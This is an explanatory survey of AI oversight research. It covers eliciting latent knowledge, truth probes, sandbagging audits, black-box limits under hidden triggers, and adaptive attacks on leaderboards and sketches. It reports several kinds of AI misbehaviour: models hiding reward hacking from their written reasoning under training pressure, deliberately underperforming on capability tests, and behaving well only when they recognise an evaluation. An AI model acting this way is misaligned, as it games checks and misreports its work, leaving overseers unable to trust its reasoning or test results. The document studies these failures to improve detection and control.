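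AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a system that predicts how proteins fold might take far less computation to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. They want a method that takes only a little more computation than training the vault's AI without safeguards, and within that limit people's understanding could fall behind the predictor's. A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. However, the best picture might have no variable for "diamond", and people would then not know how to use it to answer their question.

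These worst-case arguments describe ways that training could go wrong, but they don't show that it would. The researchers think it plausible that training on easy cases would produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They study the worst case because a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards with little warning. They conclude that developers need some reason for training to prefer the honest reporter even when both reporters give the same answers. They tried several such preferences and found none sufficient.

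### A formal version of the problem

Friedl and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams use arrows to show which variables affect which others, and distinguish chance events, an agent's decisions and the utility that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Sunshine, Y, affects three measurements, M₁, M₂ and M₃, which both the AI and its developers can see. Nobody measures sunshine itself, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility. The developers can reward an answer about temperature for matching the thermometer, but they can't reward an answer about sunshine for being right.

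An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely, so that

Pr(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the agent sees)

for every other value y′, where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate will sometimes repeat a wrong call, which is honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes can also be honest and wrong, this time because of a bad model.

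The paper calls an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally for the training reward under every change to its environment. For agents that are capable enough and can see enough to determine Y, honest answers and truthful answers are the same. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train honesty, as long as someone can tell which answers are true.

The trouble comes from the evaluator, who may be a person or another system. Suppose an AI predicts whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer's best guess determines the reward. Friedl and his co-authors call an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict an evaluation simulator. They prove two results about it:

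- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that has no preference among robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The first result holds because an agent must reproduce predictable mistakes to get the highest possible reward. If the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, and it appears in 3 of every 100 pieces of code, an honest agent that spots it earns 97 points and the simulator earns 100. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because no agent can predict them. In the second result, both agents earn 100 points in training but then disagree about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to see.

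The second result follows almost directly from its assumptions, because a strategy that uses only reward cannot separate two agents that earn the same reward everywhere in training. The result doesn't estimate how likely the simulator is to emerge. It is useful because it shows that, to solve the problem, developers would need either a training process that favors honest agents for reasons other than their behaviour, or information from inside the model.

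Some of the other assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The agent and the developers share one set of variables, which excludes the case where the AI's model of the world has no concept of a diamond. The evaluator has an accurate model of the world and errs only because it cannot see everything. The results about capable agents also assume that an answer affects nothing except the agent's reward. That assumption fits questions about recorded footage better than a working vault, where the reporter's answers decide which plan the system carries out.

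### Reading truth from activations

A language model represents the text it is processing as lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If people choose the weights so that statements they know to be true score higher than statements they know to be false, other true statements may also get high scores. People train an easy-to-hard probe on a simple task, such as comparing two numbers, in the hope that it will also work on questions they can't answer.

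There is some evidence that probes can recover answers that a model represents but doesn't give. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. These models weren't trained to mislead a probe, though, so the test was easier than the one an overseer might face.

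Unsupervised methods use no labels at all. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes each claim and makes two copies, one ending in "True" and the other in "False". The probe then gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two copies are correct. Exactly one copy should be correct, so the probabilities should add up to 1 and one of them should be near 0. CCS chooses the weights that minimise the average of

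(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. If the probe gives an uncertain 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives an inconsistent 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 1.13.

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. Suppose each prompt mentions a professor who has endorsed one of two answers. The professor agrees with exactly one copy of each claim, so a probe that detects the professor's agreement can achieve the same loss as one that detects truth. The two probes disagree whenever the professor is wrong, but without labels the method cannot determine which one detects truth.

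Another method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the differences between the two copies' activations vary most. If truth shifts the difference by 1 either way along one direction, and the professor's agreement shifts it by 2 either way along a perpendicular direction, the variances are 1 and 4. PCA then picks the agreement direction, and the resulting probe is right only half the time if the professor is right half the time.

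The concept these methods find therefore depends on what stands out in the model's activations, and it may not be the one developers want. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a related method, which searches for labels that are logically consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. The researchers chose an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, then gave a 70-billion-parameter model pairs of poems and asked it to judge which was better. The method did no better than guessing at identifying the preferred poems, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

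### What misled the probes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested these methods on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using data with distracting features.

The main task was to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it is the most salient to the model.

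These averages understate how much an adversary could lower accuracy. The professor endorsed the right solution about half the time, which presumably did not lower accuracy. An average loss of 10 points then implies a loss of at least 20 points on the problems where the professor was wrong, and an adversary would choose only those problems.

Changing the question did not reliably change what the methods detected. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each statement in a set of political statements was factually correct. The output of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They also asked which comments in a set of news comments were sexually explicit, and all but one method tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

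Unbalanced data caused a different problem for CCS and PCA, which first subtract the average effect of ending a claim in "True" or "False". If every training claim is correct, the copies ending in "True" are the correct ones, so this step should also remove the information about truth. Both methods did get much worse on such data. They should fail for the same reason when every claim is incorrect, but they did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

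Safety work often involves data like this, since most code that an AI writes is harmless. The researchers had the methods rank sequences of computer commands by safety, and measured the chance that a safe sequence ranked above a malicious one. Guessing would give 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those examples, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one.

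The methods were also too confident about questions with no objective answer. When mathematics problems are mixed with political opinions, a good readout should give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics problems. This share is 50% if the two groups have identical scores and approaches 100% if the opinions all score in the middle. It stayed below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method.

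Ensembles and combined methods sometimes resisted distractions better, but none did so reliably. One ensemble combined 128 or 256 probes and reversed any that disagreed with the majority. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. A third approach trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and easy labels. A majority vote cannot remove an error that most of the probes share.

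The tests gave unsupervised probes an advantage they would not have in real use. An unsupervised probe does not show which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers used the correct labels to decide. Without those labels, a failure might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. The study also left out methods that fine-tune the model, and models that deliberately interfere with the readout.

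### Training against a readout

In all these experiments, the model had not been trained against the readout. If developers penalise a model whenever a readout detects bad behaviour, training can lower the penalty either by reducing the behaviour or by making the readout miss it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Google looked for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a high score. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

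Suppose that at the start 100 of every 1,000 solutions used a shortcut, and that shortcuts then increased by 26%, the same percentage as the features that suggest them.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who read only the reasoning would think the problem was shrinking when it was growing. When the reasoning mentioned no shortcut, the chance that the model had taken one anyway rose from 1.2% to 5.0%. Google could detect this only because it also had evidence from the solutions.

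The figures come from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so they may not apply to other models. But in a comparable run after Google hid the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google treats this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these incidents make the models' alignment harder to judge, because observers may miss misbehaviour or mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models could also inherit the misleading style if developers begin training them on the affected models' reasoning. The essay adds that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk report, which limits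 the damage to its published safety claims.

The impossibility theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate an honest agent from an evaluation simulator, so developers have a reason to use information from inside the model. But if they train on that information, they may lose it as independent evidence. Google's measurements concern written text, and probes on activations might be easier or harder to corrupt in this way.

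Excluding the readout from the training reward reduces the pressure on it but does not remove selection. Suppose a readout flags 90% of dishonest models and no honest ones, and developers discard every flagged model and train another. If half of all training runs produce honest models, about 9% of the models that pass will be dishonest. If only one run in a hundred produces an honest model, about 91% of the models that pass will be dishonest, even though the readout is as accurate as before.

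## Estimating rare failures and hidden abilities from a limited set of tests

Developers who can't rely on a readout can still run a model on many inputs and watch what it does. But the worst failures are usually rare, and a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. In both cases, developers have to estimate something they didn't see in their tests.

### What clean tests show

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n random tests. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so passing all n tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.0003, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests with no failures.

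The bound assumes that the developer tests one model once. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each of which fails on 3 inputs in 10,000, and releases one that passes all 10,000 of its tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The released version's clean record is therefore weak evidence of a lower failure rate, because the developer was likely to find a version that passed even if none had a lower rate.

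The bound also assumes that people will use the model on the same kinds of inputs as in the tests. If no input is more than C times as likely in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3C/n. With 10,000 clean tests and a C of 1,000, the model could fail 30% of the time. The test results don't show how large C is. If people use the model on inputs that testing could never have produced, there is no bound.

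Even rewording a request can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had roughly a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. The worst of the 25 rewordings raised that chance to 19%.

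### Triggers that tests miss

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be when tests and real use differ. A black-box tester sees only the model's outputs. The model behaves exactly like a safe model except on a hidden set of inputs, called the trigger. Trigger inputs make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in use. For example, developers might test a self-driving car on very few snowy roads, and a customer might then drive it only in a snowy region.

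Let L be the difference between the model's average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs, where losses run from 0 to 1. For any method of estimating risk from m random tests, the expected error on either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares the two models. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests contains the trigger, so both models produce the same results and the tester must give them the same estimate. Their true risks are at least δL apart, so the estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If the two models are equally likely, the tester faces that model half the time, so the average error is at least δL/4.

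Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs but one in ten inputs in use, and the model fails exactly when the trigger appears. A set of 10,000 random tests then has a 90% chance of showing no failures. In that case, the tester would calculate an upper bound of 300,000 failures in a billion uses, when the real number is 100 million. By Srivastava's formula, no analysis of the test results can guarantee an average error below about 2.3 percentage points. The tester would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

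#### Testers who choose their questions

A tester could instead choose each input in light of the earlier results. Someone who thinks of snow can simply test the car in snow. To rule out such shortcuts, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that each new input has the same chance ε of containing it whatever the tester has learned so far. The chance of finding it in m tests is then at most mε, and the minimum error is

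(εL/4)(1 − mε).

In the example, this is about 0.000002, or one ten-thousandth of the minimum for random tests. A randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in use as in testing, so a tester who always reported zero risk would be off by only 0.00001. An error this small could still matter for a failure that must never happen, but it doesn't show that a tester who chooses inputs freely could miss a large risk.

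Srivastava gets that stronger result from cryptography. Whoever deploys the model holds a secret key and can use it to make every deployment input a trigger, while a tester without the key has practically no chance of producing one. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and on the tester being unable to run the model's trigger check separately. This setup describes deliberate sabotage better than it describes an accident in training.

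These are all worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. Developers also tend to know something about how people will use a model, from past logs or a limited release. However, one kind of trigger needs no secret key. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be triggered by the absence of any sign of testing, which is rare in tests and common in use.

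#### What a probe adds

A probe that reads the model's internal activations might detect the trigger directly. Srivastava defines its quality γ as the share of trigger inputs it flags, plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. If the probe flags a fraction q of the inputs in use, the estimated share that contain the trigger is

(q − false alarm rate)/γ,

with a standard error of at most 1/(2γ√m) for m inputs.

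A probe that flags 90% of trigger inputs and 5% of others has a γ of 0.85. If 10% of inputs contain the trigger, the probe flags 13.5% of all inputs on average, and the formula gives the correct rate, (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error is at most 0.6 percentage points. A probe with a γ of 0.1 would need about 72 times as many inputs to guarantee the same precision.

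Much of this gain comes from the inputs rather than the probe. The calculation needs a random sample of inputs from real use, and a tester who ran the model on 10,000 such inputs would see about 1,000 failures without any probe. A probe is more useful when failures are hard to recognise from the outputs.

The probe must also be as accurate on the real trigger as it was on the examples used to measure its quality. If it missed the real trigger completely, it would flag only 4.5% of inputs. The formula would then give −0.6%, and a tester would conclude that the model had no trigger.

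### Failures too rare to sample

A developer who doesn't know how people will use a model could test it on a very broad distribution that gives every possible input some probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest this as a way to catch models that behave well only during training. But some inputs could be far more likely in use than under this distribution. If some are a billion times as likely, guaranteeing less than one failure in a million uses requires a failure rate below one in 10¹⁵ under the broad distribution, which is too low to confirm with random tests.

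Wu and Hilton therefore compared ways of estimating probabilities too small to estimate by sampling. They used language models with only one, two or four layers, and asked how often random inputs would make a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about four billion inputs. The methods they compared could run each model only 65,536 times.

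#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each one to correct for the oversampling. Suppose one type of request always causes a failure and makes up one in a million requests in normal use. A tester draws 1,000 requests from a distribution in which that type makes up half, and sees about 500 failures. Each counts as 0.000002 of a failure, because the type is 500,000 times as common in the test as in normal use. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

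The estimate can be too low if the search misses a type of failure. If the model also fails on another type of request that makes up ten in a million, and the tester's distribution almost never produces it, the estimate will usually still be one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million. Nothing in the sample will reveal the error. An adversary who knows how the tester searches can look for failures that the search is likely to miss.

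#### Activation extrapolation

The other approach estimates the failure rate without having to find any failures. It fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, which turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

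This is the presumption of independence again, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both will be extreme on one input in 100 million. But if the second part is extreme in one of every 1,000 cases where the first is, the true failure rate is one in 10 million, ten times the estimate. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly contain no failures.

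In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. However, before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer would not have those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same data without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no failures among the rarest cases and gave an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

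They also tested a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. If each step keeps the tenth of activations closest to producing the failure and then generates new variations on them, nine steps correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The method's estimates were less biased but varied more. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, the method did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better because of its upward bias.

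The new method also relies on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit at extreme values. A trigger that produced activations unlike any in the sample could cause similar errors.

#### Many answers to one question

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one safe answer to a request doesn't show that the model will always answer it safely. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, picking words partly at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

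To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations. They sampled answers from this version, then weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from just 500 answers. But it depends on the unsafe version producing the kinds of harmful answer that the original would, and on an AI judge recognising them. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a capable misaligned model might cause harm in ways the judge would miss.

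#### Forecasting from the worst cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the worst requests in a small test to predict the worst request in a much larger deployment. For each request they estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that −ln p for the worst requests should shrink by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten requests with the highest p in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

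The table gives an invented example in which −ln p shrinks by a third at each step.

| Requests | Worst expected p | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.6 | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | 2.0 | Forecast |

In experiments with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across their main tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests.

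Both sets of requests came from the same source, but Jones and colleagues point out that real adversaries may adapt. Someone who tries 100,000 requests and learns from each answer could find a much worse one than 100,000 independent draws would produce. A hidden trigger is an even harder problem, because if none of the 900 test requests contains it, the ten worst will not reflect it. The forecast also depends on so few requests that whoever assembles the test could change it by leaving out a handful.

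### Searching for failures and training them away

Wu and Hilton point out that adversarial training is closely related to importance sampling. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate of its failure rate means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them.

After such training, the same search is no longer a good test. Suppose a model fails on ten inputs in a million, and a search can find nine of them. Training fixes those nine and leaves the tenth. Repeating the search would then find nothing, although the model still fails on one input in a million. A different search method might find the remaining failure. Wu and Hilton note that robustness against one kind of search generally transfers poorly to others.

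Methods that don't search for inputs might reduce failures that a search would miss. Latent adversarial training, for instance, trains the model to behave well even when its activations are disturbed, so developers don't need to know which input would cause the disturbance. Developers could also train a model directly to lower an estimate from activation extrapolation. But this training could lower the estimate by making the independence assumption less accurate, without making failures rarer.

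#### Situations too dangerous to stage

Developers cannot safely run some tests. For example, they can't give an agent control of a power grid to find out whether it would cause a blackout. Instead, they could train a second model to predict what the agent would do, use a classifier to check each prediction for harmful behaviour, and penalise the agent whenever the classifier finds any. Repeating this process would be a form of adversarial training that avoids the danger of running the real test.

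However, the classifier receives only the predictions. A predictor that leaves out anything alarming could match an accurate one on every situation that developers have been willing to stage, just as the human simulator matches the direct translator on every question that people can check. With such a predictor, the agent could avoid penalties without becoming safer. This form of adversarial training therefore appears at least as hard as eliciting latent knowledge.

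The argument applies to schemes that rely on predictions nobody can check. Developers could build a realistic imitation of the power grid instead, but the agent might recognise it as a test.

Researchers could also search for a text that makes the model misbehave. This is easier in one respect, because they can check whether the search succeeded by running the model on the text without acting on its output. But a thorough enough search can get almost any output from almost any model. A bad output might therefore show only that the search was powerful, and be weak evidence of what the model would do when nobody is manipulating it. Researchers have no agreed definition that separates such outputs from evidence of how the model normally behaves.

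### Tests that a model could fail on purpose

A low score on a capability test is only a lower bound on what a model can do, although developers may want to use it as evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Even with good prompts, the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

To study hidden abilities safely, researchers use models whose hidden ability is already known. A password-locked model performs badly unless the prompt contains a password, so its developers know how well it can perform. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning, which requires someone to judge the model's answers but not to supply correct ones, also often worked but was less reliable.

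#### Steering and switching off components

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several techniques for recovering hidden abilities. It found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover them, but steering, which adds a fixed change to a model's activations, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) challenge the finding about steering. They look for the direction in which a model's activations differ between honest and deliberately poor performance. They then set the activation in that direction to the value it has when the model performs honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. Performance stayed low until the activation passed a threshold, and then it rose sharply, which may explain why smaller changes had failed.

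On eleven password-locked models answering multiple-choice questions, this method recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. On models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, it recovered between 44% and 99%. It failed on models with a further modification that disrupts their activations each time they run.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) switch off some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. They choose the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. In four models, this recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and lowered honest performance by at most 1.25 percentage points.

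Both methods start with examples of the same model performing honestly and underperforming. The researchers could get honest performance by using the password or changing the instructions, but a tester who suspects a model of hiding an ability may have no such examples. Le and colleagues found that the relevant direction depends on how the model came to underperform, so a direction learned from a model instructed to do badly did not unlock a password-locked model.

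#### A blind audit

Taylor and colleagues tested what auditors can do without this information. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were honest but had distracting quirks. A second team had to identify the underperformers without knowing how the models were trained.

After 160 hours of work without being allowed to train the models, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one underperformer and wrongly classified all three honest models as underperformers. Different prompts raised the honest models' scores about as much as the underperformers' scores, and the auditors suspected one honest model partly because they overestimated its ability. Deception probes correctly flagged the underperformer that the auditors missed, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, so the auditors did not trust them.

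In the next phase, the auditors could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration recovered the full hidden ability of one underperformer. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the relevant test for the other, but the researchers later confirmed that it would have worked there too. Training on other tasks worked less well because a model can underperform on just one subject.

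Recovering a hidden ability proved easier than showing that a model had hidden one. One honest model improved by 10 percentage points on a science test after seeing a single demonstration. One underperforming model improved by about 35 points on a test where it had been hiding only 13. An improvement after training can come from a hidden ability, better use of an ability the model was not hiding, or new learning.

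The improvements may also be inflated because the auditors kept whichever stage of training scored best. On a 100-question test where a model is right half the time, chance gives the score a standard deviation of 5 points. If ten stages were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 7.7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen stage on new questions would remove this bias.

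Comparing a model with similar ones could help testers tell hidden abilities from those it learns during finetuning. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training only a random fraction of a model's parameters and measuring how well it picks up a behaviour. Testers then do the same with models of similar size that they believe lack the behaviour. If the suspect model learns much more easily than the others, it may have had the behaviour already. This method depends on finding suitable models for comparison. That was a weak point in the audit, because the auditors' trusted model responded to different prompts than the other honest models did.

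The source of an improvement matters less to a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the test task itself as a short-term way to remove sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform to pursue their own goals, because those models might resist the training. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which nobody could provide for a task that no person or trusted model can do.

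## Adversaries who learn from the estimator's earlier answers

Developers usually run a test on each new version of a model and use the scores to decide what to change next, so later versions depend on earlier scores. Each score reveals a little about the hidden test data, and someone who collects enough scores can use them to get a high score without doing well at what the test is meant to measure.

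Suppose a competition keeps n = 10,000 yes-or-no labels secret and reports what share of them each submission gets right. If contestants write all k submissions before seeing any scores, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any reported accuracy is off by more than ε to

2k e^(−2ε²n).

If the labels are a random sample unrelated to the submissions, then with 400 submissions there is a 95% chance that every reported accuracy is within 2.2 percentage points of the truth. With a million submissions, the margin grows only to 3.0 points. A submission based on earlier scores violates this assumption, because those scores were computed from the labels.

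### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A slightly stronger version works like this:

1. A contestant submits 400 lists of coin flips. Their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50%, the contestant reverses every answer in it, so that a list with a score of 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%.
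3. For each label, the contestant takes a majority vote of the 400 lists and submits the result.

The leaderboard reports about 56% accuracy for this last submission. The submission would get 50% on new labels, since it contains no information about them.

To see where the 56% comes from, start with a single list. Its score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and a normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. After step 2, a list is therefore right about any given label with probability

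1/2 + 1/√(2πn),

which is 50.4%. Among k votes on a label, the correct answer gets k/√(2πn) more than half on average, or 1.6 votes when k is 400. The standard deviation of the vote count is √k/2, or 10 votes. The correct answer is thus ahead by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and wins 56.4% of the time. When k is much smaller than n, the reported accuracy is approximately

1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n).

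The square root of k appears because the average lead grows in proportion to k, while the random variation grows only with √k.

Combining the lists by majority vote inflates the score far more than picking the best list, which would score only about 51.5%. With 4,000 lists, the best would score about 51.8% and the majority vote about 69%.

The contestant reacts to the scores only once, after submitting all 400 lists, but that is enough to change how the error grows. According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), the largest error among k queries grows as √(log k/n) if they are all fixed in advance, but the guarantee weakens to √(k/n) with just two batches.

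Rounding the scores doesn't help much, because the attack works as long as the rounded scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1 percentage point here. Blum and Hardt note that the competition company Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places. That leaves any leaderboard with up to 10 billion labels open to the attack.

Their defence, the Ladder, reveals fewer scores. It shows a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Few random lists set a new record, and the contestant learns almost nothing from the rest. In a simulation with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce.

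The Ladder's proven guarantee is much weaker than its performance in that simulation. For 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, the theorem limits the error only to about 16 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin. That is larger than the error the coin-flip attack caused under ordinary scoring. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of labels, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved this to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. Both guarantees cover only the best score so far, so a contestant doesn't get an accurate score for every submission.

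### Small summaries of large data

The leaderboard's secret is its data. Other estimators have no secret data but make random choices, and their answers can reveal those choices.

A sketch is a small randomised summary of a large data set. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple one that estimates the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. It assigns each number a random sign, adds up the signed numbers and squares the total. For 3 and 4, the result is 49 if the signs match and 1 if they differ, so the average is 25, the correct answer.

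This works for any list chosen without knowledge of the signs. But an attacker can ask about a list with a 1 in two positions and 0 everywhere else. The answer is 4 if the two signs match and 0 if they differ. With 10,000 positions, 9,999 such queries reveal which signs match. The attacker can then submit a list of 1s and −1s that follows the signs, and the estimate will be 100 million when the true value is 10,000.

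Practical sketches combine many such totals, but the same problem can arise even if nobody intends an attack. Woodruff and Zhou point out that an optimisation program may use the same sketch at every step, so each input depends on earlier answers.

#### Breaking CountSketch

CountSketch is a widely used method for finding the largest entries in a long list, such as the internet addresses that receive the most traffic. In each of ℓ rows of buckets, it assigns every entry a random bucket and a random sign, and stores only the signed total in each bucket. To estimate an entry, it looks up its bucket in each row and corrects for the sign. Other entries in the same bucket add noise, so it takes the median of the ℓ results. If people choose inputs without seeing any answers, the number of queries it can answer accurately grows exponentially with ℓ.

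Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* that with adaptive inputs, the sketch fails after a number of queries merely proportional to ℓ. Each query in their attack contains fresh random noise and two equally large entries, A and one other, and the sketch has room to report only one of them. When it leaves out A, the noise has probably lowered A's estimate relative to the other entry's. The attacker adds the noise from the queries that left out A to one final input, and the sketch fails to report A even though A is by far the largest entry.

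The arithmetic is the same as for the leaderboard, with rows in place of labels. In simulations, about five queries per row made the bias as large as the sketch's normal noise. For a sketch with 100 rows, that is about 500 queries. A bias four times as large takes about 8,000.

Cohen and colleagues also built a more robust version that adds carefully chosen noise to its answers. The number of adaptive queries it can withstand grows as ℓ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of rows therefore roughly quadruples the number of queries the robust version can withstand, while it only doubles the number needed to break the median estimator.

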